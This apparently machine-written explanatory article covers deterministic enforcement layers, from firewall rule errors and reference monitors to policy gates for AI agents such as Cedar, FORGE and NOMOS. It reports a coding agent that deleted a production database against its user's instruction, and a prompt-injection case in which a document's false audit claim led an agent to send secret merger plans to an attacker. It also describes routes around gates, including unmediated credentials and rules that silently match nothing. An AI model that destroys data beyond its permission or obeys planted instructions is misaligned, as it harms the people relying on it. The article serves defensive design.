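# How deterministic enforcement layers fail, and what they can guarantee for AI agents

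## What an enforcement layer does and the five conditions it depends on

A deterministic enforcement layer is program code that sits outside the person or program taking an action and allows or blocks each action by fixed rules. Network firewalls are the most familiar kind. Operating systems use such layers to control who may open a file, brokers use them to cap the size of a trade, and software companies now sell them to control AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. "Deterministic" means that the same input always gets the same answer, which nobody can promise of a language model, but deployed layers still keep failing.

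### The decision as a function

An enforcement layer computes a function. It takes a proposed action with its arguments, plus some facts that it can look up, and returns one of two answers. Write P for the policy (the set of rules the layer enforces), a for the action with its arguments, and F for the facts. Then

decision = f(P, a, F), which is either *allow* or *block*.

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) spell out this function for FORGE, their tool for checking what AI agents do. Before an action runs, FORGE gathers facts about the action, who is asking for it and earlier events that may have influenced it. It then derives everything the policy's rules entail from those facts. FORGE blocks the action if the conclusions include "deny", allows it if they include "allow" but not "deny", and applies a default if they include neither.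 The rules are written in Datalog, a database language in which evaluation always terminates with a single result, so every request gets a verdict.

Suppose a customer of an online shop reports a broken coffee machine and asks for a $320 refund, and the shop's AI agent decides to pay. The agent's language model can only produce a tool call, a structured request to run a function, which in this case names the refund function, the order and the amount. A gateway intercepts the call before it reaches the payment software and passes it to a policy engine. *Understanding Cedar policies*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation for its own agent gate, gives an example of a refund rule written in Cedar, a language for access rules. The rule permits a refund if the user is called John, the tool is the refund tool, the request came through a particular gateway and the amount is under $500. If the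 user is John, the $320 request matches the rule, so the gateway forwards the call and the customer gets the money. A request that matches no rule is refused, as an $800 refund would be here. A "forbid" rule overrides any number of "permit" rules, so an operator can stop all refunds by adding a single line, as one of AWS's code samples does for emergencies.

The inputs to this decision are not equally trustworthy. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that facts about the user come from a signed token that the model cannot alter, while the amount comes from the model. With this rule, the gate can keep the amount below $500 but cannot check whether $320 is the amount the shop owes.

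F can also include what an agent did earlier in a session. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes, for example, a rule that permits a sale of shares only if somebody approved the same sale within the past hour. But the calling program supplies the session's identifier, and each new session starts a new count, so a cap of ten refunds per session does not limit the total number of refunds. Rules can also use another model's output. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* lists conditions on a classifier's score for how much a request looks like an attack, so a rule with a fixed threshold can still depend on an estimate.

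An enforcement layer gives the same input the same decision only if the input includes the clock and everything else in F. AWS writes that Cedar gives identical requests the same decision regardless of "system state", but one of the rules it uses to illustrate this refuses refunds on orders more than 90 days old, so the same request can pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday.

### Four layers of this kind

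Firewalls control the flow of traffic between networks or hosts with differing security postures (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009, *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy*). The simplest sort, the packet filter, decides separately on each packet, the small unit in which networks carry data. Under a State of Missouri technical standard, the filter examines the packet's source address, destination address, port and protocol, then passes the packet on, drops it with an error message, or drops it silently. NIST (2009), the US standards agency, notes that such filters keep no record of earlier packets and do not analyze a packet's content. A packet filter can therefore block a whole service, but it cannot tell a harmless message to an open service from a harmful one.

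A web application firewall (WAF) inspects that content before each web request reaches the application. It typically compares parts of the request with patterns of known attacks, such as a database command in a form field meant for a surname. To do so, it has to decode and parse the request, which the application then does again with its own code.

The access control list is older than either. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, is still the standard reference and defines the list as those who have authority to access some object. It describes a wall around each object with a guard at the door, who needs to know who may enter and have a reliable way to tell who is asking. In its airline example, a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings but may not print the passenger list.

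For an AI agent, the enforcement layer controls access to tools. Amazon's version became generally available on March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It works outside the agent's code, so a security team can change the rules without changing the agent. It blocks everything unless a rule permits it. It also omits tools that the policy would always refuse from the list the agent receives, so the model doesn't learn about them from that list. TechInformed's *AWS lets AI agents pay through Stripe and Coinbase* describes a related service for agents that buy things, which enforces spending limits for each session in the infrastructure rather than relying on the agent to keep to its budget.

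### A rule in a prompt and a rule in code

An easier way to give an agent a rule is to write it into the prompt, the instructions that the model receives. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. Her opening example is a coding agent that deleted a production database after its user had clearly told it to change nothing. She attributes the loss to relying on a request to the model instead of controlling its access to the database.

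Baracaldo, a researcher at IBM, sorts policies by how precisely they are defined and how they are enforced. A definition can be strict ("remove social security numbers") or fuzzy ("do not flatter the user"), and enforcement can be hard, meaning deterministic code, or soft, meaning that a model does the judging. Strict rules belong with hard enforcement, while fuzzy ones need soft enforcement because nobody can define flattery as a condition that code can test. She finds that people throughout the field make the mistake of relying on prompts for rules that code could enforce. She doesn't object to using prompts to guide a model toward sensible plans, as long as nobody mistakes the guidance for a control.

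Palumbo and colleagues compared prompt instructions with enforcement by a system called FORGE. They gave an agent access to classified files and email, told it in its prompt not to leak data, and asked it to summarize a document that contained a planted instruction (prompt injection). In all five trials, the agent believed a false claim in the document about a mandatory compliance audit and sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker. When FORGE enforced a rule on information flow, the attack failed in all five trials, and the agent still completed its legitimate task each time. In a second test, on a group of agents doing drug-safety research, 40 unauthorized accesses got through over 15 trials with prompts alone, and none did with FORGE.

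The leak test used only five trials and GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that newer ones have long overtaken. A current model would probably fall for that audit story less often. But a better model would only lower the rate, and the argument for the gate doesn't depend on how often the model is fooled.

On AgentDojo, a larger benchmark of such attacks, FORGE cut the attack success rate from 14.1 percent to 0.9 percent, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 83.7 to 62.5 percent. Actions that FORGE denies never run, so the attacks that still succeeded presumably used actions that the policy did not forbid, given the facts FORGE had.

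### The reference monitor

The classic account of what makes such a layer trustworthy comes from Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them would write programs to attack it. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, a checker that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what that program's user may do. The panel made three demands on the mechanism:

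- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must invoke it every time.
- It must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

The report applies these demands to GCOS III, an operating system then in use, and shows that it fails them. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. But to read or write a device, the program had to call the supervisor, most of which ran with that confinement suspended, so the system did not always invoke the check. If the supervisor itself is counted as the checker, then the checker had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze in full. The system was also open to tampering, since testers had already broken in several times. The panel put little weight on break-in tests as proof of safety, because a failed attack leaves the state of the system unknown.

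Anderson acknowledged that a reference monitor depends on the system having correctly identified its users, on someone having secured the building and the communication lines, and on the hardware working. An outside authority supplies the list of permissions, and the monitor doesn't check whether that list is right, so even a perfect monitor will enforce any mistakes in it.

Saltzer and Schroeder turned the demand for constant invocation into a general principle, complete mediation, which requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. The principle also covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Their principle of least privilege requires every program and user to work with the smallest set of permissions the job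 needs, which limits the damage when a check is missing or wrong. For example, an agent that holds no payment credentials of its own cannot bypass the gate to pay someone. They also warned that focusing narrowly on mechanisms, especially ones "logically impossible to defeat", can produce false confidence in the whole system.

### From "the layer blocks X" to "X does not happen"

Whoever installs a layer wants to conclude from its blocking X that X will not happen. That step is sound if five conditions hold.

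1. The rule matches what its authors meant.
2. Every route to X passes through the check.
3. The check evaluates the action as the system will carry it out.
4. The policy fits the system as it is now.
5. The check is running, and the system acts on its answer.

These five conditions are enough to prevent X. Suppose they all hold and X happens anyway. Some request led to X, and the check evaluated that request because every route passes through it. The check evaluated the action the system then performed, which was X. The policy matches what its writers intended and still fits the present system, so it returns "block" for X. The check was running and the system acted on its answer, so X did not happen, which contradicts the supposition. If any one condition fails, the argument fails at that step. Palumbo and colleagues' formal guarantee for FORGE depends on nearly the same conditions: complete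 mediation, facts that faithfully describe events, a policy that represents what the user intended, and enforcement code that nobody has compromised. Their list does not separately require that the policy stay current as the system changes.

The refund gate can fail on each of the five conditions. One is that the rule must match the intention behind it. AWS states its requirement as refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts *less than* 500, so the gate will refuse John a refund of exactly $500. This is a false block, a refusal of something AWS meant to permit, and it does little harm. Saltzer and Schroeder predicted this kind of error for people who have to translate their wishes into a very different language.

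Coverage depends on whether every route the agent can use to act passes through the enforcement layer. AWS promises enforcement for the tool traffic that goes through its gateway. If the shop's agent can also run commands on a server that holds a payment key, it can send the same $800 without going through the gateway.

The check must interpret an action the same way as the system that carries it out. Suppose a rule caps refunds at 50,000 because its author was counting in cents, which makes the intended limit $500. A request for 45,000 passes. If the payment service counts in dollars, the customer receives $45,000, even though the rule is correct and the check ran.

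A rule that was once right can become wrong as circumstances change. John changes jobs and the rule still names him, or the shop starts to sell in yen and 500 now buys very little. AWS guards against one small case of this by ending open sessions when an operator adds or updates a rule that depends on session history, because their history no longer matches the rules.

The last condition can fail because of a setting. AWS lets operators put a single rule in a "log only" mode, which records the rule's result but blocks nothing. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* offers the same mode for the whole engine. The mode is for testing, and someone has to remember to switch it off. A check can also crash, and the system then either allows actions (fails open) or refuses them (fails closed). A person with the right permissions can override a refusal.

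Determinism means that the function f always returns the same answer for the same policy, action and facts. This doesn't guarantee any of the five conditions, which concern where the policy came from, which requests reach f, whether its inputs describe the real action, and what the rest of the system does with its output. Determinism makes a layer easier to test, because an engineer can replay a logged request and get the original decision. It also helps attackers, because a request that the layer wrongly allows once will get through again until somebody changes the rule or the facts.

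## Mistakes in rules written by people: the evidence from firewalls

A rule has a specification error, and fails the first of the five conditions, when it does not match what its writers intended. These errors are best documented in firewalls, because administrators have written firewall rules by hand for decades and the rules are simple enough for a program to check for many kinds of mistake.

### First match wins

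A packet-filtering firewall has an ordered list of rules, each of which pairs conditions with an action, either accept or deny. It checks each packet against the rules in order and takes the action of the first rule that matches. If no rule matches, it takes a default action, which is to deny in the examples here.

Suppose the list is:

1. Allow all traffic from 10.0.0.0/8.
2. Deny traffic to port 22 from 10.1.2.0/24.

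10.0.0.0/8 covers the roughly 16.8 million addresses that start with 10, and 10.1.2.0/24 covers the 256 that start with 10.1.2. Port 22 is normally for SSH, a service for logging in to another machine. The administrator probably wanted to let the internal network connect to anything, but stop one group of machines, say public terminals in a library, from logging in to servers.

When a terminal at 10.1.2.7 tries to connect to port 22, rule 1 matches because the address starts with 10, and the firewall lets the packet through without checking rule 2. Rule 2 never applies to any packet, because every address that starts with 10.1.2 also starts with 10. Swapping the two rules fixes this, because the deny rule then blocks the terminals' SSH traffic and the allow rule handles the rest.

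The firewall is working as designed, and each rule is fine on its own. Someone who searches the list for a rule about port 22 will find one and may conclude that the block works.

Rule order matters only in some policy languages. In Cedar, a "forbid" always overrides a "permit", so people can't make mistakes by putting rules in the wrong order, but they can still write a rule that is too broad or names the wrong machine.

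### How two rules can interfere

Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005) set out the standard classification of conflicts between firewall rules in *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies*. They call interference between two rules an anomaly, and treat some anomalies as errors and others only as warnings.

| Anomaly | Relation between an earlier rule E and a later rule L | Example | Status |
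| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shadowing | E matches everything L matches, and their actions differ, so L never fires | E allows all traffic from 10.0.0.0/8; L denies port 22 from 10.1.2.0/24 | Error |
| Generalization | L matches everything E matches and more, and their actions differ | The same two rules, swapped | Warning |
| Correlation | Each matches some packets that the other matches and some that it doesn't, and their actions differ | E denies all traffic from 10.1.2.0/24; L allows port 80 from 10.0.0.0/8 | Warning |
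| Redundancy | Both take the same action, and removing one of them changes no decision | E allows all traffic from 10.0.0.0/8; L allows port 80 from 10.1.2.0/24 | Error |

The repaired SSH list counts as a generalization, which is only a warning because administrators write exceptions this way on purpose. Correlation is harder to judge because the list doesn't show whether the administrator chose the order of the rules. In the table's example, a request from 10.1.2.7 to port 80 matches both rules, and the firewall refuses it only because the deny rule comes first. Redundancy lets nothing through by mistake, but Al-Shaer and colleagues call it an error because extra rules slow the firewall down. They also define irrelevance, where a rule covers traffic that never passes through the firewall.

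These definitions compare two rules at a time, but several earlier rules can also combine to keep a later one from ever firing. If one rule allows the lower half of 10.1.2.0/24 and another allows the upper half, a later rule that denies the whole block never fires, although neither earlier rule alone shadows it.

To see how often people make such mistakes, Al-Shaer and colleagues asked 12 network administrators to turn a written security policy into firewall rules. On a single firewall with about 40 rules, the number of anomalies was about 8 percent of the number of rules for experts and 27 percent for beginners. On a network with three firewalls and about 90 rules, the figures were 18 and 39 percent. Many of these anomalies were redundant rules, so the rate of actual holes was well below these percentages.

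### Wool's two surveys

An exercise can't show what rules companies use, and companies rarely share their rule sets. Avishai Wool of Tel Aviv University saw some because he led the development of a commercial firewall analyzer. His surveys are still the classic measurements, but the rules in them are old, dating from 2000 to 2005.

*A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (2004) covers 37 rule sets for one product, Check Point's FireWall-1, from organizations such as banks, carmakers, hospitals and universities. The average set had 144 rules and the largest had 2,671. Wool didn't know what each organization wanted its firewall to do, so he took the position of an outside auditor and counted violations of widely accepted practice. He looked for 12:

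- no rule that drops all traffic addressed to the firewall itself
- three broad built-in settings, which allow DNS (the internet's name service) over TCP, DNS over UDP, and ICMP (network diagnostics) from anywhere to anywhere
- management of the firewall over insecure protocols, from more than five machines, or from outside the network (three errors)
- letting through NetBIOS, the Windows file-sharing services, or the portmapper, which gives access to Unix remote procedure calls (two errors)
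- named groups of addresses that include machines on more than one side of the firewall
- inbound rules that allow any service
- outbound rules that allow any destination.

Nine of the 12 errors appeared in more than half of the firewalls. Almost 80 percent of the firewalls allowed both inbound traffic for any service and insecure access to the firewall itself. Only one firewall had just one error.

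Wool suspected that complicated rule sets were worse, and measured complexity as

RC = rules + objects + i(i − 1)/2.

Objects are the named machines and groups of addresses that the rules refer to, and i is the number of network interfaces, so the last term counts the pairs of networks between which traffic can pass. The average RC was 1,121. The best-fitting line predicts about ln(RC) + 1.5 errors, or roughly six at an RC of 100 and just over eight at 1,000. Every firewall with three errors or fewer had an RC below 100, but two of the rule sets below 100 had six errors or more.

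Software version also seemed to matter. Rule sets on version 4.1 or later averaged 7.17 errors, compared with 9.63 on older versions. Check Point had turned off the three broad settings by default and added a setup wizard that avoided two more errors, so the average could have dropped by five. Wool thought the drop was smaller most likely because companies that upgraded from an older version kept their old rules and settings.

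The larger study, *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2010), used 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, 54 from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco's PIX. Wool replaced an earlier list of errors, most of which applied only to Check Point, with 36 that could occur on either brand. Twenty-one concern inbound traffic, such as Telnet and database access, nine concern outbound traffic, and five concern traffic between internal networks. The last is any rule that allows every service to every destination. Wool counted each kind of error once per firewall, however many rules caused it. A company with a website has to admit web requests, so he counted inbound web traffic as an error only if it could reach more than 256 addresses, reasoning that hardly any network has that many web servers.

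More than 80 percent of the firewalls let over 256 internal addresses send email directly to the outside, and more than 60 percent allowed outbound peer-to-peer file sharing. More than 60 percent had at least one rule that allowed any service to any destination. Forty-two percent allowed inbound traffic to Microsoft's file-sharing services, a common route for worms.

PIX firewalls have a different rule format, so Wool needed a new complexity measure, FC. For Check Point, FC is rules × interfaces + objects. For PIX, it is the number of lines in the configuration file minus 50, to discount boilerplate. Errors again rose with complexity, at about 8 log₁₀(FC) − 10, which gives 14 of the 36 errors at an FC of 1,000 and 22 at 10,000. In the technical report behind the study, *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (2009), the median PIX firewall had six errors and the median Check Point firewall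 had 14. PIX configurations were simpler, which explains some of the gap, but they still had about five fewer errors at equal complexity. Wool guesses that administrators found the PIX language so unpleasant that they wrote less of it.

In the later study, newer software made no difference for either brand. Wool thinks the earlier improvement came from better default settings. All of the later study's 36 errors came from rules that administrators had written, and neither company had changed how such rules worked.

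### How much the surveys prove

The firewalls Wool studied were not a random sample. The organizations in the 2004 study had paid for an audit, and those in the later one had bought analysis software, in some cases because they felt their rules had become too complex to manage. The percentages therefore probably overstate how badly the average firewall was configured, though the data can't be used to work out by how much. Wool points out that worms such as Blaster spread widely even though a well-configured firewall could easily have blocked them. Their spread suggests that many firewalls had serious holes, but it can't support a figure like 42 percent.

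*Firewall Rule Complexity Studies* (2011), a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, raises a second objection, that Wool had an interest in finding badly configured firewalls because his company, AlgoSec, sells firewall analysis tools. Wool replied in the comments that this was no secret and that he had used the company's products in the studies. He published his definitions, so readers can discount any error they think was counted unfairly. Outsiders can't repeat the count, because the later rule sets were shared under nondisclosure agreements.

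A more important problem here is that Wool measured departures from good practice, which are not the same as specification errors. He concedes in his technical report that the most common error, sending email from many addresses, may be appropriate for a small company. His method can also miss errors, since a rule that gives the wrong department access to the payroll server would look normal to an outside auditor. Wool stresses the errors his count misses and says that the real protection may be worse than his results suggest.

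The sampling objection does less to weaken the evidence for a link between complexity and errors. If companies sought help because their rules were either complicated or visibly bad, the sample has too few simple, well-configured firewalls. Including more of them would have strengthened the correlation, so the bias is more likely to have weakened it than to have created it.

But the correlation doesn't show that complexity makes people worse at writing rules, because Wool counted kinds of error, and a longer list has more chances to contain each kind. Suppose an administrator is equally careful with lists of any length, so that each rule has a 1 percent chance of introducing a given error. A list of 10 rules will then contain that error about 10 percent of the time, and a list of 100 rules about 63 percent of the time.

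This matters for Wool's advice to give a new network its own small firewall instead of adding rules to the main one. If errors come at a constant rate per rule, splitting a list spreads them over more machines without removing any. The rate may well rise with the length of the list, because shadowing takes at least two rules, and a list of 10 rules has 45 pairs while a list of 100 has 4,950. Splitting the list would leave fewer pairs within each firewall. But the experts in the 12-administrator exercise had more anomalies per rule with three firewalls than with one, partly because firewalls on the same path can also contradict each other.

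Later researchers have looked at how firewalls present their rules to people. Karlstad University's *Towards more usable firewalls* describes work by Artem Voronkov, who interviewed system administrators about their problems and defined four measures of how usable a rule set is. He also found that people's preference between two ways of displaying the rules depended on their expertise.

### Access policies since 2020

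More recent measurements come largely from access policies for cloud services and applications. Researchers can read many of these policies in public code, and the mistakes in them are familiar. For example, *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Microsoft researchers exposed 38 terabytes of data in 2023 through a download link whose access token gave full control of a storage account instead of access to one dataset.

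Mostofa and colleagues collected 228 GitHub projects that use the policy languages Cedar, OpenFGA or Rego. They ran the developers' own policies through each language's validator, a program that checks syntax, names and types. The validators rejected 55.7 percent of the Cedar statements, 52.7 percent of the Rego policies and 40.6 percent of the OpenFGA models. These figures are evidence of sloppy files more than of rules that grant access they shouldn't. In one large monitoring project, all four policy files failed only because a small configuration file was missing, and the rules themselves were sound. A validator also usually catches a mistake before it can do harm.

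The study's larger question was whether language models could write the policies instead. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro read each project's code, comments and documentation, but not its existing policy, and drafted a new one. If the validator rejected the draft, a model repaired it using the error message. Between 99 and 100 percent of the final policies were valid. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 then used the same material to write test requests with expected answers. The drafted policies gave the expected answer 98 to 99.6 percent of the time in OpenFGA, 82 to 86.5 percent in Cedar and 76 to 80 percent in Rego.

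Some of those disagreements come from errors in the tests, since human reviewers judged between 3 and 9 percent of a sample to be faulty. But the ranking of the languages follows complexity. Most OpenFGA tests depended on one condition or none, while more than a third of the Cedar and Rego tests depended on six or more. The disagreements are counted per decision, which avoids the flaw in Wool's count, but the three languages differ in other ways too, and models wrote the rules.

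Validators and tests cannot settle whether a rule matches what the developers meant, as a case from the same study shows. In a photo-sharing project, the developers' policy let one user, called JoePublic, view one album. The drafted policy let any logged-in user view it. Mostofa and colleagues regard this as a sensible generalization, and given the name they may well be right. The new rule passed the validator and all 16 tests, but it would also have passed if the developers had meant a single person, because neither the drafting models nor the testing models had seen the user's name.

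Older models had similar trouble. In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) gave GPT-4 lists of requests to allow or deny. It wrote 100 policies with no syntax errors, which handled 84 percent of the requests correctly. When it worked from loose English descriptions instead, most of its policies were too broad. Descriptions in a strict, SQL-like format produced precise policies in most cases. GPT-4 is long out of date, but a person or a newer model would also have to guess what a vague description meant.

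*Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (2025) describes a system in which a language model extracts the intended rule from an administrator's plain-language text. The system then checks the rule for conflicts before it reaches a real firewall. This sensible precaution can catch contradictions, but it will miss a misunderstanding that creates no conflict. The next section covers the related job of turning written policies into gates for AI agents.

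### What automatic analysis finds

A program can easily find much of what Al-Shaer and Wool describe. *The Margrave Tool for Firewall Analysis* (Nelson, Barratt and colleagues, 2010) describes a tool that translates a firewall's configuration into logic and answers questions about it. An administrator can ask which packets a firewall lets in, which rule is responsible, and which rules never apply. Margrave can also compare the rules before and after an edit and list examples of packets that the firewall would treat differently.

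One Margrave example, simplified from a real question on a help forum, has two firewalls in a row. The outer one has a rule that lets the manager's computer reach the web, but the manager's traffic is still blocked. Margrave traces the block to a later catch-all rule. The inner firewall replaces the manager's address with its own, so the outer firewall's rule for the manager's address never matches. Allowing the inner firewall's address is an obvious fix, but it would also let everyone else behind that firewall reach the web. The administrator can see this before making the change by using Margrave to compare the two versions of the rules.

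Nelson and colleagues also ran the tool on a company's working firewall with 1,108 rules. In 23 seconds, it found that 900 of them never applied to any packet. For 270 of the 900, an earlier rule with a different decision covered at least part of the same traffic, so the firewall handled that traffic differently from how the dead rule prescribed. The administrators were shocked. This is only one firewall, and some of the dead rules were probably leftovers, a problem covered in the section on outdated policies.

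The analysis tool can itself be wrong about how a firewall behaves. In the Linux firewall iptables, a rule can jump to another list and return, so the rules aren't always evaluated in a single pass from top to bottom. *Semantics-Preserving Simplification of Real-World Firewall Rule Sets* (2016) mathematically defines how a subset of iptables handles a packet and proves that certain simplifications of the rules preserve every decision. Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, verified each step. *Provably Secure Networks* (Diekmann, 2017) presents a verified tool that turns an iptables rule set into a graph. The tool divides all internet addresses into groups, and the graph shows which groups may connect to which for a chosen service, such as SSH. A person can inspect the graph, or a program can check it against a stated policy.

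None of these tools can detect a rule that is consistent with the others but doesn't do what the administrator intended. Suppose an administrator means to give the payroll office, at 10.1.2.0/24, access to a database, but types 10.1.3.0/24, which is the visitors' network. The rule overlaps with no other, so there is no anomaly, and Diekmann's graph will correctly show that 10.1.3.0/24 can reach the database. A second company could have exactly the same file, but with its payroll office really at 10.1.3.0/24. Any program that reads only the file must give both companies the same verdict, and will be wrong about one of them, because the file doesn't record which network the administrator meant.

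An administrator can add the missing information by writing down what the policy should achieve and having a tool check the rules against it. The check catches the typing error if the requirement names the right network. But the requirement can also contain errors, and Nelson and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect administrators to have formal requirements at all. Margrave instead shows administrators specific packets, so that they may notice one that the rules handle wrongly.

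In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) attribute leaks of customer data at Dow Jones and Verizon to policies that the systems followed exactly but that did not match what the administrators believed they had written. Their tool, PolicySummarizer, calculates the full set of resources that a cloud policy gives access to and has a language model simplify the description. It then measures how closely the simplified version matches the exact one, and uses the exact one if the match is below a threshold set by the user. In a user study, accuracy in reviewing policy changes rose from 39 to 93 percent on the hardest task.

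In one example, a musician wants to publish some songs and lyrics from cloud storage. The policy allows access to everything and then denies access to everything except two folders, which is hard to check by eye. The exact description of what it permits is over 4,000 characters long. PolicySummarizer reduces that to two short patterns, one for the songs and one for the lyrics. A musician who had meant to publish a third folder would notice that it was missing.

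## Mistakes when written policies are turned into gates for AI agents

Firewall administrators write rules in the firewall's own language, but a company that deploys an AI agent usually starts from a policy document written for human staff. Somebody has to translate that document into rules that code can enforce, and a language model can draft them. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz et al., 2025) describes an early system that compiles a policy document into guard code for an airline agent's tools. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) counts the errors that arise in this translation.

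### From a sentence to a rule

The airline policy in their study contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." NOMOS, their compiler, turns it into a rule with five parts: an identifier, a type, the tools it guards, a condition, and the original sentence, which lets people audit the rule later. Here the type is "forbidden", the tool is the one that changes the flights in a reservation, and the condition is that the reservation is in basic economy.

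A forbidden rule blocks a call while its condition holds. The other type, a precondition, blocks a call until its condition holds, for example until the customer has confirmed. If the gate is missing a fact, a forbidden rule lets the call through, while a precondition blocks it, so NOMOS favors preconditions for policy sentences about confirmation and authorization.

The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, so an agent's claim that the customer agreed has no effect. Each confirmation covers one attempt to make a change.

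The compiler has four passes:

1. *Parse.* Ordinary code splits the document into clauses.
2. *Extract.* A language model drafts candidate rules for each clause. It can only fill in "block when ⟨condition⟩", using a fixed list of conditions that a person has prepared, and code then works out the rule's type. When models wrote rules freely, some came out reversed and blocked the permitted case. The model does the whole job five times, and NOMOS later drops any rule that fails to appear in a majority of the runs.
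3. *Resolve.* Code checks each candidate against the list of tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects the defective ones.
4. *Materialize.* Code writes out the surviving rules, with a report of every repair and rejection.

The basic economy rule is wrong, even though it passes every check. Its condition is on the list, the tool exists, and the tool takes the reservation number that the condition needs. But another clause lets basic economy customers change their cabin if they keep the same flights, and the airline's agent uses the same tool to change flights and cabins. The gate therefore refuses upgrades that the policy permits. Yu and colleagues looked at 15 of the rule's refusals, all for attempts to change only the cabin, and identified four as clear false blocks. Their handwritten rules for checking the compiled ones contained the same mistake.

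### Rules that cannot work

The model drafted 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for an online shop. The *Resolve* pass found defects in 29 of the airline rules and 7 of the shop rules.

| Defect | Airline (of 79) | Retail (of 53) | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rule blocks the tools that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 | Remove those tools from the rule |
| The rule demands confirmation for lookups | 5 | 0 | Limit the rule to tools that change something |
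| The condition reads an argument that the tool lacks | 8 | 1 | Remove the tool from the rule |
| Nothing can satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 | Reject the rule |
| The rule covers "all tools" and code cannot narrow it | 11 | 2 | Reject the rule |

The first defect is a deadlock. The shop's policy requires the agent to begin by authenticating the customer, using either an email address or a name and zip code. Four candidates blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookups needed for authentication, so the agent could never have used any tool. NOMOS keeps the rule but exempts the two lookups.

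The airline requires an explicit yes from the customer before any action that updates the booking database. Five candidates applied this rule to a total of eight tools that only read or calculate, so the agent would have needed the customer's permission to check whether a flight was on time.

A condition can also depend on an argument that the tool doesn't take. The shop's policy, for example, requires the agent to collect all the items to be changed into a list before calling the tool. One candidate applied this requirement to the tools that change an order's address and payment method, which take no list of items. The gate could never have evaluated the condition, so it would have blocked those tools permanently.

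The same mismatch can instead leave a rule that never blocks anything. A version of the gate for AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, treats a forbidden condition as false if the argument it checks is missing. One condition, meant to catch messages to unknown recipients, checked an argument named "recipient". The email tool's argument was named "recipients", so the rule did nothing. In tasks set in Slack, 15 of 105 attacks got through rules with this kind of mismatch. None got through after a further check replaced the condition with a broader one.

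Some rules set conditions that can never be met, such as requiring authentication at the airline, whose agent has no tool for authenticating anyone. Others are wildcards, which apply to every tool because the model didn't work out which tools the clause was about. When Yu and colleagues let wildcards through as an experiment, a rule about who is entitled to compensation was applied to the tool that books flights.

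No candidate named a tool that didn't exist. The model had combined real tools and real conditions in ways that could not work.

These counts can include one misread sentence up to five times, because the candidates come from five runs over the same document. Most candidates were duplicates (42 for the airline and 45 for retail), and only 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules were left at the end. A second experiment shows the effect of the checks more clearly. Yu and colleagues drew a fresh set of candidates, froze it, and compiled it with the checks on and off. Without any checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could never have worked, while every rule could work with all the checks on.

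A larger model didn't solve the problem. A frontier model drafted 91 airline candidates, six of which read arguments that their tools lacked. It also produced an authentication rule that guarded all 14 airline tools and would have refused every call.

The checks examine each rule separately, so they miss some deadlocks between two rules. If each of two rules blocks the tool that would satisfy the other, neither can ever be satisfied. Yu and colleagues wrote a file with two such rules, and it loaded without a warning.

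### A rule that was backwards

A third policy, for a telephone company, tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before it sends a payment request. During development, NOMOS turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. The rule passed all the static checks because the tool it named existed and its condition could be true or false.

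Yu and colleagues caught the backwards rule by running the new rules over old transcripts of an agent working without a gate. They used only the conversations that the benchmark had scored as successes, and counted how often each rule would have refused a call. The backwards rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

The same condition also applied to the tool that restores a suspended phone line. It made sense there and would have refused none of 44 calls, so the right fix was to keep the condition for that tool and remove it from the other.

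This test is easy to run, because the gate is deterministic and the recordings already exist. It flags any rule that would have refused at least 90 percent of a tool's calls in successful conversations, so it finds rules that block nearly everything. It misses the basic economy rule, which is wrong only for some requests. A high refusal rate also doesn't always mean that a rule is wrong. The airline's confirmation rule would have refused five of six bookings in successful conversations, and most such refusals arose because the agent had made a second change after getting only one yes. Because the test counts refusals, it can't detect a rule that blocks too little.

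### What the compiled rules stopped

Yu and colleagues tested the finished gates on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which one model plays a customer and another plays an agent that has to help while following company policy. The agent ran on Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight model, for 250 airline conversations and 456 retail ones. They measured violations against separate rules they had written by hand, 16 for airline and 11 for retail, because a gate scored against its own rules would look perfect.

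With the gate, the share of the airline agent's state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3 percent (234 of 353) to 2.6 percent (3 of 116). In retail, it fell from 30.8 percent (188 of 611) to 6.9 percent (40 of 582).

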